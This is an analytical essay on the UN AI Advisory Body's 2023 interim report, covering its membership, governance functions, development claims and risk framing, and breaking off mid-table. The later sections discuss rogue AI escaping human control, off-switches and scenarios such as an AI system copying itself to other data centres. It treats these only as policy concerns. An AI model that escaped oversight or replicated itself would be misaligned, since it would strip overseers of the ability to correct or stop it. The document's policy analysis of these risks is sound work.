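# The UN AI Advisory Body's 2023 interim report: how it framed AI's risks, opportunities and governance gaps

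## What was the interim report, and who wrote it?

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) describes, in about thirty pages, what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for the world, what harm it could cause, and why existing laws, standards and forums fell short of governing it. Its authors were the 39 members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed eight weeks before its release. They published it as an interim report on 21 December 2023 and took comments until 31 March 2024. Their final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed on 19 September 2024. Both reports are advisory and create no legal obligations, and no government signed either.

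The Advisory Body came late to AI governance. By the end of 2023 the European Union had nearly finished its AI Act, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, and the OECD, the G7 and a summit at Bletchley Park in England had each produced principles or declarations. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, read the interim report partly as an attempt to "identify and claim a role for the UN" among these efforts. Kaye is a law professor and a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, so this reading comes from someone sympathetic to the UN.

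### From proposal to publication

In the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, published in 2020, Guterres announced a plan for a "multi-stakeholder" advisory body on AI, made up of states, UN entities, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. When he set the body up on 26 October 2023, he appointed individuals rather than organisations. Delegates would have needed instructions from their governments and employers, and would have been very unlikely to agree on a thirty-page report by Christmas. Individuals could agree that quickly, but their agreement does not commit any government or organisation.

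In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres pointed to a year of rapid advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. He asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and the opportunities AI offers for development.

The UN AI Advisory Body had very little time to write the report. According to the timeline in its later slide deck, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the members first met online on 27 October and first met in person on 7 and 8 December, in New York. The body published the report thirteen days later. The haste shows in paragraph 77, which contains the phrase "global AI global governance" even in a later, professionally designed version. Kaye, who liked much of the report, found some passages hard to decipher and advised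 readers to treat the wording as a starting point.

More people took part in the consultation than in the drafting. In its press release on publication day, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the UN invited comments from anyone. By the time of the final report, the Advisory Body counted more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts.

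### The mandate and the members

The body's terms of reference, which appear in an annex to the interim report, provide for 38 members and a member secretary. Guterres was to choose them for a balance of gender, age, region and expertise, and they would serve in their personal capacity. They had to give him and the UN's member states a high-level analysis of options for international governance by 31 December 2023. Their second report, due by 31 August 2024, could make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency".

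A new agency was a possibility from the start, but the members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums, build on existing platforms, and respect "current UN structures as well as national, regional, and industry prerogatives". An agency with real powers over AI developers would have conflicted with several of these requirements. The body also had modest resources. Outside donors paid for its work, and a small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, supported it.

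The United Nations' official list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), contains 39 names. Only Gill's has no country beside it, which suggests that he was the member secretary. The others were selected from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and the whole group represented 33 countries.

At least five members worked for technology companies. James Manyika was a senior vice president at Google, Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Natasha Crampton was Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Hiroaki Kitano was chief technology officer of Sony, and Nazneen Rajani was a lead researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Several others were serving government officials, including Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for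 digitalisation and AI; Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates; and He Ruimin, the chief AI officer of Singapore's government. Two members were professors at Chinese institutions, and Anna Abramova ran the AI centre at MGIMO, Moscow's university for diplomats.

The body also included critics of the industry. Abeba Birhane, then an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, had audited datasets that companies use to train their models and found racist and misogynistic material. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, had long argued for tighter regulation of technology companies. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was concerned instead about threats that could end in human extinction, and had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies them.

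Artigas and Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired the body. In paragraph 21, the members wrote that the use of AI for development should not rely on "the benevolence of a handful of technology companies". The evidence on whether the company members softened the text is inconclusive. The members wrote in paragraph 49 that self-regulation is not enough and that states must enforce binding norms, which suggests they did not. But Kaye found it puzzling that a report so concerned with concentrated power never raises competition law, the usual tool against it.

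In a notice in the annexes, the members described the interim report as "a majority consensus" and added that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". They affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The final report, published nine months later, uses the same phrase. The members did not record who disagreed or about what.

Much of the interim report's wording is cautious. It describes the safety of openly released models as still under debate (paragraph 17), and the members "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding global rules (paragraph 73). This caution may reflect disagreements among members from organizations as different as OpenAI and Mozilla, but eight weeks of drafting and the label "interim" would also have encouraged it. It is safest to read any given sentence as something most members could accept, and as poor evidence of what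 a particular member believed.

### The argument and its principles

The members start with what they call a global governance deficit, in paragraphs 12 to 15. They say a few companies in a few states control AI and collect most of its rewards, its harms fall unevenly, and existing rules are a patchwork in which many countries have no say. They next discuss AI's opportunities and what countries need to seize them, then its risks, and finally the governance that might address both.

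Guterres had listed the tasks in the reverse order, with governance first and opportunities last. The members' order fits their claim in paragraph 4 that AI needs governance "not merely to address the challenges and risks" but also to spread the benefits. The order also sets the report apart from the previous month's Bletchley summit, where participants mostly discussed AI's dangers.

In paragraph 9 the members report broad agreement that the governance deficit exists and that the UN has a role in closing it. Guterres had chosen them, so there was little doubt that they would see a role for the UN. They qualify this finding in paragraph 8, where they write that the UN "holds no panacea", but in paragraph 14 they call it "uniquely positioned".

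Paragraphs 46 to 56 set out five guiding principles. AI governance should be inclusive, serve the public interest, and develop alongside data governance. It should also rest on universal, networked collaboration between states and others, and be anchored in the UN Charter, human rights law and agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals. Kaye thought these principles were too abstract to govern with. On data, for example, the members ask in a single sentence for personal data to be both protected and actively used, but give no rule for when the two conflict. He was also surprised that a report anchored in human rights law never mentions the UN's human rights office. The UN AI Advisory Body's final report kept all five principles almost word for word.

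### Why the Sustainable Development Goals are the yardstick

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals that the UN's member states adopted in 2015, with 2030 as the deadline. They cover areas such as poverty, hunger, health, education, clean energy and climate, and each goal has more specific targets. In paragraph 4, the UN AI Advisory Body describes the extent to which AI helps achieve these goals as "a key measure of our success".

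The interim report judges AI's benefits by the SDGs partly because of the body's mandate. At the launch Guterres had described the 2030 agenda as "in deep trouble", suggested that AI could help turn it around, and asked specifically for ways to use AI to speed up the SDGs. One argument for the choice is that every member state had already accepted the goals, so a body addressing 193 governments could use them without first negotiating what counts as a benefit. The goals also concern needs that markets often serve badly. By this measure, AI that made only the leading countries richer would be a failure, however capable it became. The report therefore insists in paragraph 21 that "current market practices alone" will not be enough.

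The SDGs are less convincing as a measuring tool. The members specified no indicator for using them this way, and progress on child mortality or school attendance depends on so many things besides AI that nobody could work out AI's share from the statistics. The SDGs are also better suited to measuring benefits than avoided harms, since the figures would not show that a safety rule had prevented a disaster.

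### "Form follows function"

The members call their method "form follows function" in paragraph 79. They name seven functions that international AI governance must perform, without yet deciding which institution should perform them. The functions range from regular scientific assessment, the least binding, to compliance and accountability, the most binding. In paragraph 57, the members leave open whether individual institutions or a network should take them on.

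The Advisory Body reviewed eleven existing bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. It concluded in paragraph 44 that no existing model could be copied exactly, because AI has too many uses and involves too many kinds of actor.

This had practical advantages. A government that would refuse to consider an "IAEA for AI" might still discuss whether somebody should track AI incidents. The members could also consult before committing to a structure, and they included that choice in the consultation questions at the end of the report. It probably also helped them work within a mandate that raised the possibility of a new agency but warned against duplication.

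The members left institutional form slightly less open than paragraph 79 suggests, though what they decided is vague. In paragraph 15 they write that any institution or network should be "anchored in the UN's universal framework", and in paragraph 53 they call for new coordinating and supervisory functions, which they would entrust to "a new organizational structure".

Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), two civil society organisations, objected that the members held up existing institutions as examples without analysing how effective they are or what such models would mean for human rights. They reviewed seventeen governance mechanisms in their own study to fill this gap. Their objection is fair, because the members drew lessons from these institutions about what an AI regime should do, and it is doubtful that a new body should be given a task that an existing one performs badly. Kaye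 similarly complained that the members did not indicate which functions were advisable now, though a table of expected timeframes gives some sense of order.

In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It wrote in paragraph 181 that the case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far", and that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. It left open the option of creating an agency later if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated".

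The interim report may have started with a firmer position on accountability. In one early version, the contents page describes Function 7, the hardest of the seven, as accountability "through binding norms", but the heading in the body says "based on norms". The later designed version uses "based on norms" in both places. The United Nations press release, however, lists "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions.

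The most likely explanation is that a draft had the stronger wording and somebody softened the heading late, before the contents page and press release could be updated to match. The contents pages are out of date elsewhere too. Even in the designed version, the entry for Function 5 omits the words about sharing open-source models that appear in the heading. None of these documents shows who changed Function 7, or why.

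The wording differs more than the substance. Paragraph 73 still allows for binding global norms, alone or alongside voluntary ones, and the members expected enforcement to take more than three years to set up. Kaye, working from the published text, still summarised Function 7 as a compliance role based on "legally binding norms and enforcement".

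## What did it say AI could do for development, and what stood in the way?

The UN AI Advisory Body made most of its case for AI's benefits in two boxes. Box 1 is a case study on climate change, and Box 2 gives examples of what AI could do for individuals, economic sectors, science, public services and the UN itself. Neither box cites a source, and Box 2 mixes what AI already did in 2023 with what the members hoped it would do. Paragraphs 17 to 23 explain why most countries could not benefit.

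### The climate case study

In Box 1, the interim report describes climate information as scattered across satellite images, sensors and residents' reports. It says AI could combine this information into predictions precise enough to act on, and lists four "early promises". City governments could use live maps of storm flooding to decide where to improve sewers and drains. Open databases could turn companies' net-zero reports into a continuously updated public record. Climate models, combined with data on how people move around a city, could improve early warnings and disaster relief. Better modelling could also reduce the uncertainty that puts investors off carbon removal.

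All four are hopes, and the box names no city, company or project and gives no figures. It is more useful on the obstacles. Private companies may get predictions that the communities most exposed to climate change never see. Nonprofits struggle to pay for computing and expertise, and organisations that compete for the same funding don't share their data. The members also warn that tools built without local residents and officials tend not to spread, even when the technology works.

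### Tracing the claims in Box 2

Box 2 makes two claims specific enough to trace. The first is that early-warning systems for floods were "now covering over 80 countries". This almost certainly refers to Flood Hub, a free Google service that publishes river forecasts. Google's *Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting* announced in 2023 that the service was expanding to 80 countries, covering areas where 460 million people live. Forecasters normally need local measurements of a river's flow, which many poor countries lack. Google's *How we are using AI for reliable flood forecasting* reports that the company's engineers therefore trained a neural network on data from around the world, so that it could predict floods on rivers that nobody measures. They had started in 2022 with 20 countries, 15 of them in Africa.

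The figure of 80 countries counts places where forecasts were available, not how many people received a warning or left home because of one. Google later extended the service to 100 countries and 700 million people. Google's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting* reported that a new model was as accurate seven days ahead as the old one had been at five. Two extra days' notice is a real improvement, but Google measured it itself, and only for the forecasts, not for what people did with them.

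The other traceable claim is that over a million researchers used AI tools that predict protein structures. This must mainly mean AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Biologists want to know a protein's three-dimensional shape because it largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind opened a free database of predictions in 2021, and Analytics India Magazine reported that more than half a million researchers had used AlphaFold within a year. The UN AI Advisory Body said in its final report that over 2 million researchers had used the database, and Google DeepMind (2025) put the number at over 3 million, in more than 190 countries.

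The interim report's figure of a million researchers fits this series, but these figures are also counts of use. Box 2 describes the researchers as using the tools "for drug discovery" and to understand diseases such as tuberculosis. Some certainly did, but we can't tell from a count of users how many, or whether they found a drug. The scientific result is much firmer. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and predicting protein structures had been an open problem for about fifty years.

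The rest of Box 2 is harder to check:

| Claim in Box 2 | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Translation tools cover over a hundred languages | Use |
| AI monitors endangered species such as whales and dolphins | Use, with no project named |
| Diagnostic tools detect cancers and eye diseases earlier, "thereby saving lives" | A result, with no study or figure |
| AI broadens access to maternal care in Sub-Saharan Africa | A result, with no project named |
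| AI has boosted the value of wind energy and controlled plasma in fusion experiments | Results, with no figures |
| Tutoring apps will widen access to good education | A hope |
| AI could help ease poverty and hunger | A hope |
| The UN can use AI to monitor crises and measure progress on the SDGs | Mostly a hope, though UN bodies had begun trials in areas such as predicting food shortages |

Both of the traceable figures are for Google products, and a Google executive co-chaired the body. The products may have been chosen simply because they were among the best-known examples of useful AI in 2023. But the report named neither the products nor the company, so readers could not have known whose figures they were.

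### Why most countries could not benefit

The interim report begins its argument about obstacles in paragraph 17 with the three main inputs to AI, which it calls enablers: data, computing power and talent. Only well-resourced states and large technology companies had access to all three. The specialised chips used to train AI models were in short supply worldwide, and so were people with the skills to use them.

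Many countries also lacked more basic things, such as widespread internet access. Paragraph 18 describes an "AI divide" inside a larger digital divide, and cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, that more than 2.6 billion people had no internet access. ITU's *Population of global offline continues steady decline to 2.6 billion people* (2023) gives this as a third of the world's population.

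The number of people offline has since fallen to 2 billion, according to ITU (2026). In high-income countries 93 percent of people now use the internet, compared with only 32 percent in low-income ones. Lack of a signal can explain only a small part of the global total, because 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Cost matters more. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average national income per person, about three times the usual target. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. The members were therefore right to list affordable devices and digital literacy alongside broadband and electricity.

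The interim report says that getting people online would not be enough. Entrepreneurs in lagging regions "require and deserve" the ability to create their own AI, according to paragraph 19. The report calls for countries to train models on local data or adapt foreign models to local needs, which requires investment in all three enablers and officials who know how to buy and regulate AI. Paragraph 20 adds that these "common rails" need "guard rails", and that a good test of governance is whether AI augments people or replaces them.

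In paragraph 21, the UN AI Advisory Body claims that markets and corporate goodwill will not deliver these benefits. It gives little argument there, but Box 2 lists areas where members thought markets had traditionally failed, including extreme weather forecasting, biodiversity monitoring and access to education and health care. Its final report added better evidence, from an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, which suggests that philanthropy was not making up for the market. Between 2018 and 2023, only 10 percent of the grants that foundations, most of them American, made to AI projects for the SDGs went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. Among companies working on the goals, those in developing countries other than China received 3 percent of the funding.

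The interim report concludes that governments should arrange shared access. Its short-term model is Gavi, an alliance that pools donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. It also suggests public repositories of adaptable AI models as an equivalent of generic medicines. The more lasting solution, in paragraph 23, is a "distributed-CERN". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly because none of them would build its machines alone. An AI version would link computing centres, data and researchers across many countries.

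Both analogies are suggestive, but the interim report does not develop them. A vaccine is a finished product, and a clinic needs little more than a refrigerator and a nurse to use it. An AI model is nearly free to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, and adapting it takes skilled people, all of which poorer countries lack. The CERN model deals with this better because it shares the equipment. But CERN's members pay for a facility with few commercial rivals, while an AI network would have to compete with technology companies for chips and staff. Kaye found the reference to CERN somewhat cryptic. He asked whether sharing would come from regulation or merely from state-supported incentives, and how anyone would enforce it across borders. The interim report does not answer these questions or propose a budget.

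### Missed uses

In paragraph 38 the members say that the benefits of AI can be lost through "missed uses" as well as misuse. A missed use occurs when a society fails to use AI "out of an excess of caution". They give the example of education, where AI raises worries about children's privacy and about teachers losing control of their classrooms. But hundreds of millions of students have no access to good educational resources, so keeping AI out of schools may also harm them. The members want international governance to help countries settle such trade-offs, partly by sharing information about what has worked.

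The general point is sound, since a regulator who blocks a useful tool does harm that nobody will report as an incident. But a use is only "missed" if the tool would have worked, and the interim report cites no evidence on whether tutoring apps improve learning. The example also fits badly with paragraph 18, because a student with no internet connection or electricity would lack an AI tutor even if nobody had been too cautious.

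The UN AI Advisory Body seems to have noticed the problem. Its final report attributes missed uses to "lack of trust or missing enablers", such as gaps in capacity and ineffective governance, and no longer includes excessive caution in the definition. This makes the idea less of an argument against regulation and brings it closer to the rest of the body's case.

### The objections

The most hostile response to this part of the report came from AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich. In *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), it accused the Advisory Body's members of constructing a "false balance" between risks and opportunities. It objected to weighing speculative future benefits against harms that people already suffer, and argued that efficiency gains cannot simply outweigh human rights violations.

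It also said the section on opportunities "reeks of techno-solutionism", the habit of treating political and social problems as technical ones. AI does not remove causes of hunger and poverty such as war, exploitation and unequal power. In its view, governments already know how to tackle climate change but are failing because they do not take the necessary measures.

This objection is stronger when something other than missing information holds back progress on a problem. It works well against the claim in paragraph 1 that AI could be a "game changer" in the transition to a greener future, and against Box 2's vague sentence about easing poverty. It is weaker against flood forecasting, because people on an unmeasured river did lack information. AlgorithmWatch called it sarcastic or cynical to present early warnings as a contribution to fighting the climate crisis. But paragraph 4 introduces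 the case study as being about climate change "and its impact", and warnings do help with the impact. Box 3 even lists techno-solutionism among the economic risks, though the report does not apply the idea to its own examples.

The final report is more careful about AI's benefits. In a footnote, the UN AI Advisory Body calls for "rigorous assessment by domain experts" of claims about them, and elsewhere it concedes that some claims about AI in science "might be hyped".

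Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, disagreed almost entirely with AlgorithmWatch about the climate case study (Box 1). In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, she called it "superb" because it shows how particular tools can make a complicated system easier to understand, and she asked for a similar box on making governance itself more transparent. She wrote that Box 2 "could be deleted". She found it incoherent, disliked the heading "People-assistive AI" because it blurs who is responsible for what AI does, and saw no reason to separate the UN from other public bodies. She also thought this section and others at times reduced AI to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

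Bryson is right that Box 1 is better thought out than Box 2. But deleting Box 2 would have removed the only claims about benefits that a reader could check, and the box's two best examples, river forecasts and protein structures, have little to do with chatbots.

Energy use is a more serious problem for Box 1. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that AI, especially generative AI, uses large amounts of energy, water and minerals. Kaye wrote that environmental impact makes only "a late appearance", under the function on standards. He was wrong about the placement, because Box 1 ends with a warning about AI's energy and water consumption, paragraph 37 requires environmental costs to be counted over AI's whole life cycle, and Box 3 lists strain on the climate and natural resources.

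Kaye was right, however, that the interim report does not address AI's environmental impact in any depth. Each mention is a sentence or less, none includes a number, and the only remedy proposed, in paragraphs 60 and 65, is to develop standards for measuring the impact. The report does not discuss whether AI's emissions might cancel out the savings the members hope for.

The report contains slightly more on competition policy than Kaye's criticism suggests. The members include "competitive markets" in a list of policy goals in paragraph 50, and in paragraph 22 they warn against sharing models in ways that increase concentration. But they never discuss merger control, antitrust cases or any other means of reaching these goals. They treat concentration as a shortage of computing and data that governments can relieve by supplying both to everyone else, which would leave the leading companies'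 market power untouched. AlgorithmWatch similarly complained that the report merely describes market concentration. The members may have avoided competition law because it is mostly national or European.

### What experts thought AI had achieved

Shortly before finishing its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body had the UN technology envoy's office survey experts on AI's benefits. The office invited over 1,000 people between 9 and 21 August 2024, and 121 from 38 countries replied. They rated AI's contribution to science, economic activity and 14 of the 17 SDGs, from 1 (no positive impact) through 2 (minor) and 3 (positive) to 5 (transformative). Only the 78 who reported knowledge of poorer countries answered questions about them. Some of the average scores were:

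| Area | Richer countries, so far | Poorer countries, so far | Richer countries, next three years | Poorer countries, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 3.31 | 2.08 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Economic activity | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Health | 2.67 | 2.15 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Education | 2.42 | 2.09 | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Climate action | 2.08 | 1.81 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| Poverty | 1.74 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.59 |
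| Reduced inequalities | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.47 |

Respondents saw the most progress in science, the area of Box 2's best example. They saw only minor progress on climate, the subject of Box 1. In every area, they rated AI's contribution lower in poorer countries, as one would expect from the argument about enablers.

The survey was small, and for some goals fewer than 50 people gave a rating for poorer countries. The office invited respondents largely from its own contacts and UN technology networks, and it asked only about positive effects. Both choices probably favoured optimistic answers, which makes the low scores more believable than the high ones. But to measure progress so far, the office asked respondents which examples they knew of, so some low scores may reflect benefits they had not heard about.

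## Which risks did it list, and how did it treat catastrophic ones?

The Advisory Body sorts AI's risks by cause in paragraphs 25 to 29 of its interim report, and by who or what could suffer in Box 3. It mentions the possibility that AI could end humanity in only part of one sentence, in paragraph 29, and gives it no entry in Box 3. In paragraph 70, part of a passage on emergencies, it returns to the danger of AI escaping human control.

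### Four groups of risk

Some risks come from the technical limits of AI, such as bias and the false statements that generative AI makes up, known as hallucinations. Other risks, such as deepfakes and hostile information campaigns, are "more a product of humans than AI". Others arise from how people and machines interact. Users may trust a system too much or lose skills they no longer practise, and many workers may lose their jobs. Paragraph 29 lists what the members call larger safety issues, including autonomous weapons, police surveillance and AI that nobody can control.

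Sorting risks by cause helps in choosing a remedy, since better testing can reduce bias but won't stop anyone from making a deepfake. The safety group is less coherent because it includes both police scanning crowds for faces, where the system works as intended, and uncontrollable AI, which would be an engineering failure. The two probably share a paragraph because both come up in debates over "red lines", the uses or behaviours of AI that governments should rule out.

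The members draw one red line themselves, that machines should not autonomously target and harm people. They discuss real-time biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, but only report that many jurisdictions find its use by police unacceptable. AlgorithmWatch wanted them to add identification from recordings after the event, and emotion-recognition software, whose validity it doubts. Bryson complained that they described autonomous weapons "only abstractly" and asked for well-documented cases from current wars.

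The UN AI Advisory Body took a firmer position on weapons in its final report. It rejected, on legal and moral grounds, automated decisions to kill, and listed using AI to select and engage targets autonomously among the unlawful uses that need clear red lines. It counted 120 states in favour of a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to act on the Secretary-General's call to finish negotiating one by 2026. It also suggested that AI research might one day need a red line like the restrictions on human cloning.

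### Why Box 3 sorts risks by who is vulnerable

In paragraph 30, the members call trying to make a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and changes quickly. They prefer to start from vulnerable communities and the commons (resources everyone shares). The final report explains more clearly that this approach leads policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable, as well as what the risk is.

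Box 3 has six levels. The right-hand column below applies each of them to autonomous weapons.

| Level | Examples in Box 3 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Manipulation, surveillance, threats to health and safety | People whom a weapon selects and attacks |
| Groups | Discrimination, marginalisation | People whom a system mistakes for fighters because of traits they share |
| Society | Threats to security, democracy and reliable information | Arms races and faster escalation |
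| Economy | Concentrated power, dependence on others' technology | Armies that rely on a few foreign suppliers |
| (Eco)systems | Strain on the climate and natural resources | No obvious effect peculiar to these weapons |
| Values and norms | Damage to ethical, cultural and legal norms | Weaker respect for the laws of war |

Box 3 itself mentions these weapons only under individuals and society. The other entries in the column are extrapolations from the box's headings, but they show how the scheme can draw attention to risks that might otherwise be missed. A defence ministry would already consider arms races, but might overlook the young men in a war zone whom a targeting system classes as combatants because of their age and sex.

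The scheme does not rank risks by severity or likelihood. In the final report's version of the box, a single entry on physical and mental integrity includes both loneliness and AI's interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems. A government with a limited budget could use the scheme to identify whom AI might harm, but not to decide which problem to tackle first. Extinction is also hard to fit into a scheme about vulnerability, because it would happen to everybody.

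The UN AI Advisory Body kept the approach in its final report but reduced the six levels to four: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. It also applied the method to children, who by its estimate generate a third of all data. This led to specific proposals that a general list of risks would probably not have produced, such as compulsory assessments of how an AI system would affect children and a right for them to disengage from the technology.

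Neither version lists AI systems themselves among the potential victims. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, 17 researchers, most of them at that Oxford institute, warned that people might create AI systems whose interests matter morally and then make them suffer on a large scale. They cited a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of philosophers of mind rejected the possibility of consciousness in future AI systems, though not rejecting a possibility is much weaker than expecting it. Still, a scheme built around who could be harmed is a natural place to ask whether AI systems could be.

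### What the interim report says about extreme risk

In paragraph 29 the members note a concern that uncontrollable AI might pose an existential threat to humanity. They add in brackets that there is debate over whether and how to assess such threats. They don't say whether they share the concern.

Paragraph 31 alludes to the precautionary principle, which governments adopted for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The members do not connect the principle with existential risk.

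The Advisory Body is blunter in paragraph 70, under Function 6, which covers monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses. It says that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. An even greater danger would come from "rogue AI escaping control", a scenario that in its view "cannot be ruled out". It wants the world to build the capacity to detect such dangers and respond quickly.

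In paragraph 71, the members suggest a "techno-prudential" approach to AI, modelled on central banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have paid more attention to the stability of the whole financial system as well as to individual banks, and regulators make banks hold extra capital so that one failure is less likely to bring down others. The analogy fits risks that spread through connections, as could happen if thousands of companies relied on one faulty model. But the members do not say what would replace extra capital, and no international body had the power to inspect AI developers the way bank regulators can demand to see a bank's books. Bryson wanted paragraph 71 deleted.

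Table 1, which divides the seven functions into 15 subfunctions, contains two more measures. Subfunction 3 would rate current and forthcoming AI models on a risk scale from untenable down to low or none. Subfunction 14 would create a shared emergency capacity, including "off-switches". The members expected this to take more than 36 months, which meant the end of 2026 at the earliest.

An off-switch could work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded, because the developer can no longer see or stop what they do with it. Yet Function 5 promotes sharing open-source models. The Global Priorities Institute signatories objected to that function because publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is irreversible. Someone could later remove the safeguards or add dangerous capabilities. The members did not discuss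 how the two functions would work together.

Neither of the two classifications has a separate category for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These models had been the main subject of the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union issued on 1 November 2023, seven weeks before the interim report. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' most significant capabilities. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and mentioned problems of control.

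The declaration does not mention extinction, so the Advisory Body named a worse outcome than the governments did. But the governments, which included the United States and China, stated the potential for catastrophe as a fact, while the Advisory Body reported a concern and a debate about it. One would normally expect independent experts to be more outspoken than diplomats. The Advisory Body may have been more cautious because its members needed wording that most of them could accept, or because they had been instructed to concentrate on development.

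### The dispute over paragraph 29

The Global Priorities Institute signatories thought readers could take the paragraph as encouraging them to doubt the threat. They pointed out that it mentions existential risk only as something people worry about, calls it merely possible, and then raises doubts about assessing it. They noted that leading AI companies, international leaders and relevant experts took the risk seriously, and asked for an extended discussion of it and a precautionary approach. If the members would not go that far, the signatories suggested they at least say that severe and irreversible outcomes call for more caution than others.

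This is an accurate description of paragraph 29. The signatories also complained that Function 6 "conspicuously omits explicit reference" to existential risk. It doesn't use the term, but paragraph 70 presents, without the bracketed doubts, an AI that has escaped control and poses larger risks than weapons of mass destruction, which is close to what the signatories had in mind.

Paragraph 70 does not meet the signatories' request for precaution, though. Function 6 is mostly about detecting dangers and reacting to them, but irreversible outcomes have to be prevented. The signatories proposed that governments rehearse their response to events such as an AI system copying itself to other data centres. They also wanted states to agree in advance how to respond if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power, possibly with a coordinated pause in development. These suggestions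 are practical and would not have required the members to agree on how likely extinction is.

The precautionary principle gives less guidance than its supporters sometimes suggest. Under it, governments should not wait for certainty before taking cost-effective measures, but whether a measure is cost-effective depends partly on how likely the disaster is, which the experts dispute. The members' concern about missed uses of AI is also a reason to avoid too much caution. A rehearsal is easy to justify because it costs little, but a long pause in development would need a much stronger argument.

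AlgorithmWatch objected that paragraph 29 included too much. It saw the "existential threat" rhetoric as part of longtermism, an ideology that gives great weight to the distant future and that, it said, technology companies and investors were financing. It feared that this rhetoric distracts from existing harms and could even be used to justify them for the sake of a greater future good. It also disliked the attention to "yet unknowable harms" and wanted governments to deal with known ones first.

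The interim report gives AlgorithmWatch's objection little support. The members mention existential risk in part of one sentence and spend far more space on bias, disinformation, surveillance and unequal access. They never suggest tolerating a present harm to secure a future benefit of this kind. AlgorithmWatch's concern may apply to the wider debate about AI, where attention and money are limited, but the report mostly does what AlgorithmWatch advised.

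Kaye, who shared AlgorithmWatch's priorities, came to the opposite conclusion about the report. He praised the members for doing "a real service" to a debate that had dwelt on science-fiction tools that end civilisation. He wanted them to go further by choosing particular harms, such as electoral disinformation, and setting out which rules of international law apply and who could enforce them. Kaye describes the report's balance better than AlgorithmWatch does, but he does not mention paragraph 70, where the members discuss the kind of scenario he was glad to see them avoid.

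Bryson objected to how the members talk about AI in general. She wrote that AI "is not an actor, and it is not unitary". It is a set of programming techniques and digital services, in her view, so its effects depend on what people build and how they use it. She wanted subfunction 3 to rate uses instead of models, and called subfunction 14 "silly but mostly harmless". She suggested a new sentence for paragraph 70 conceding that an AI system might temporarily escape control. Her examples were errors in airline pricing and "flash crashes", in which automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes, and she noted that people had resolved such problems quickly.

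She is right about many ordinary risks. A language model that is harmless in a translation app can be dangerous in a hospital, and a rating of the model alone would miss this. But a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon is a risk wherever it is available, since nobody can know in advance who will use it. People could also lose control of AI without it being a single actor, because one system that pursues a goal its operators did not intend would be enough. Flash crashes are not very reassuring either, because stock exchanges have an off-switch in their power to halt trading, and the members were proposing to build one for AI.

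### What experts feared in 2024

In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body dealt with the dispute largely by concentrating on the near future. The report's main account of risks no longer mentions an existential threat. Extinction comes up only in paragraph 190, as something people had raised in consultations, and in the next paragraph the members explain that they focused on near-term risks and opportunities, "based on science".

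Part of the evidence came from a survey called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which the UN technology envoy's office ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office invited experts from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, then added more through referrals, particularly from regions less represented in debates about AI. The survey received replies from 348 people in 68 countries. They rated how concerned they were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, overall and in 14 example areas. On the overall question, 71 percent were concerned or very concerned.

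| Example of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
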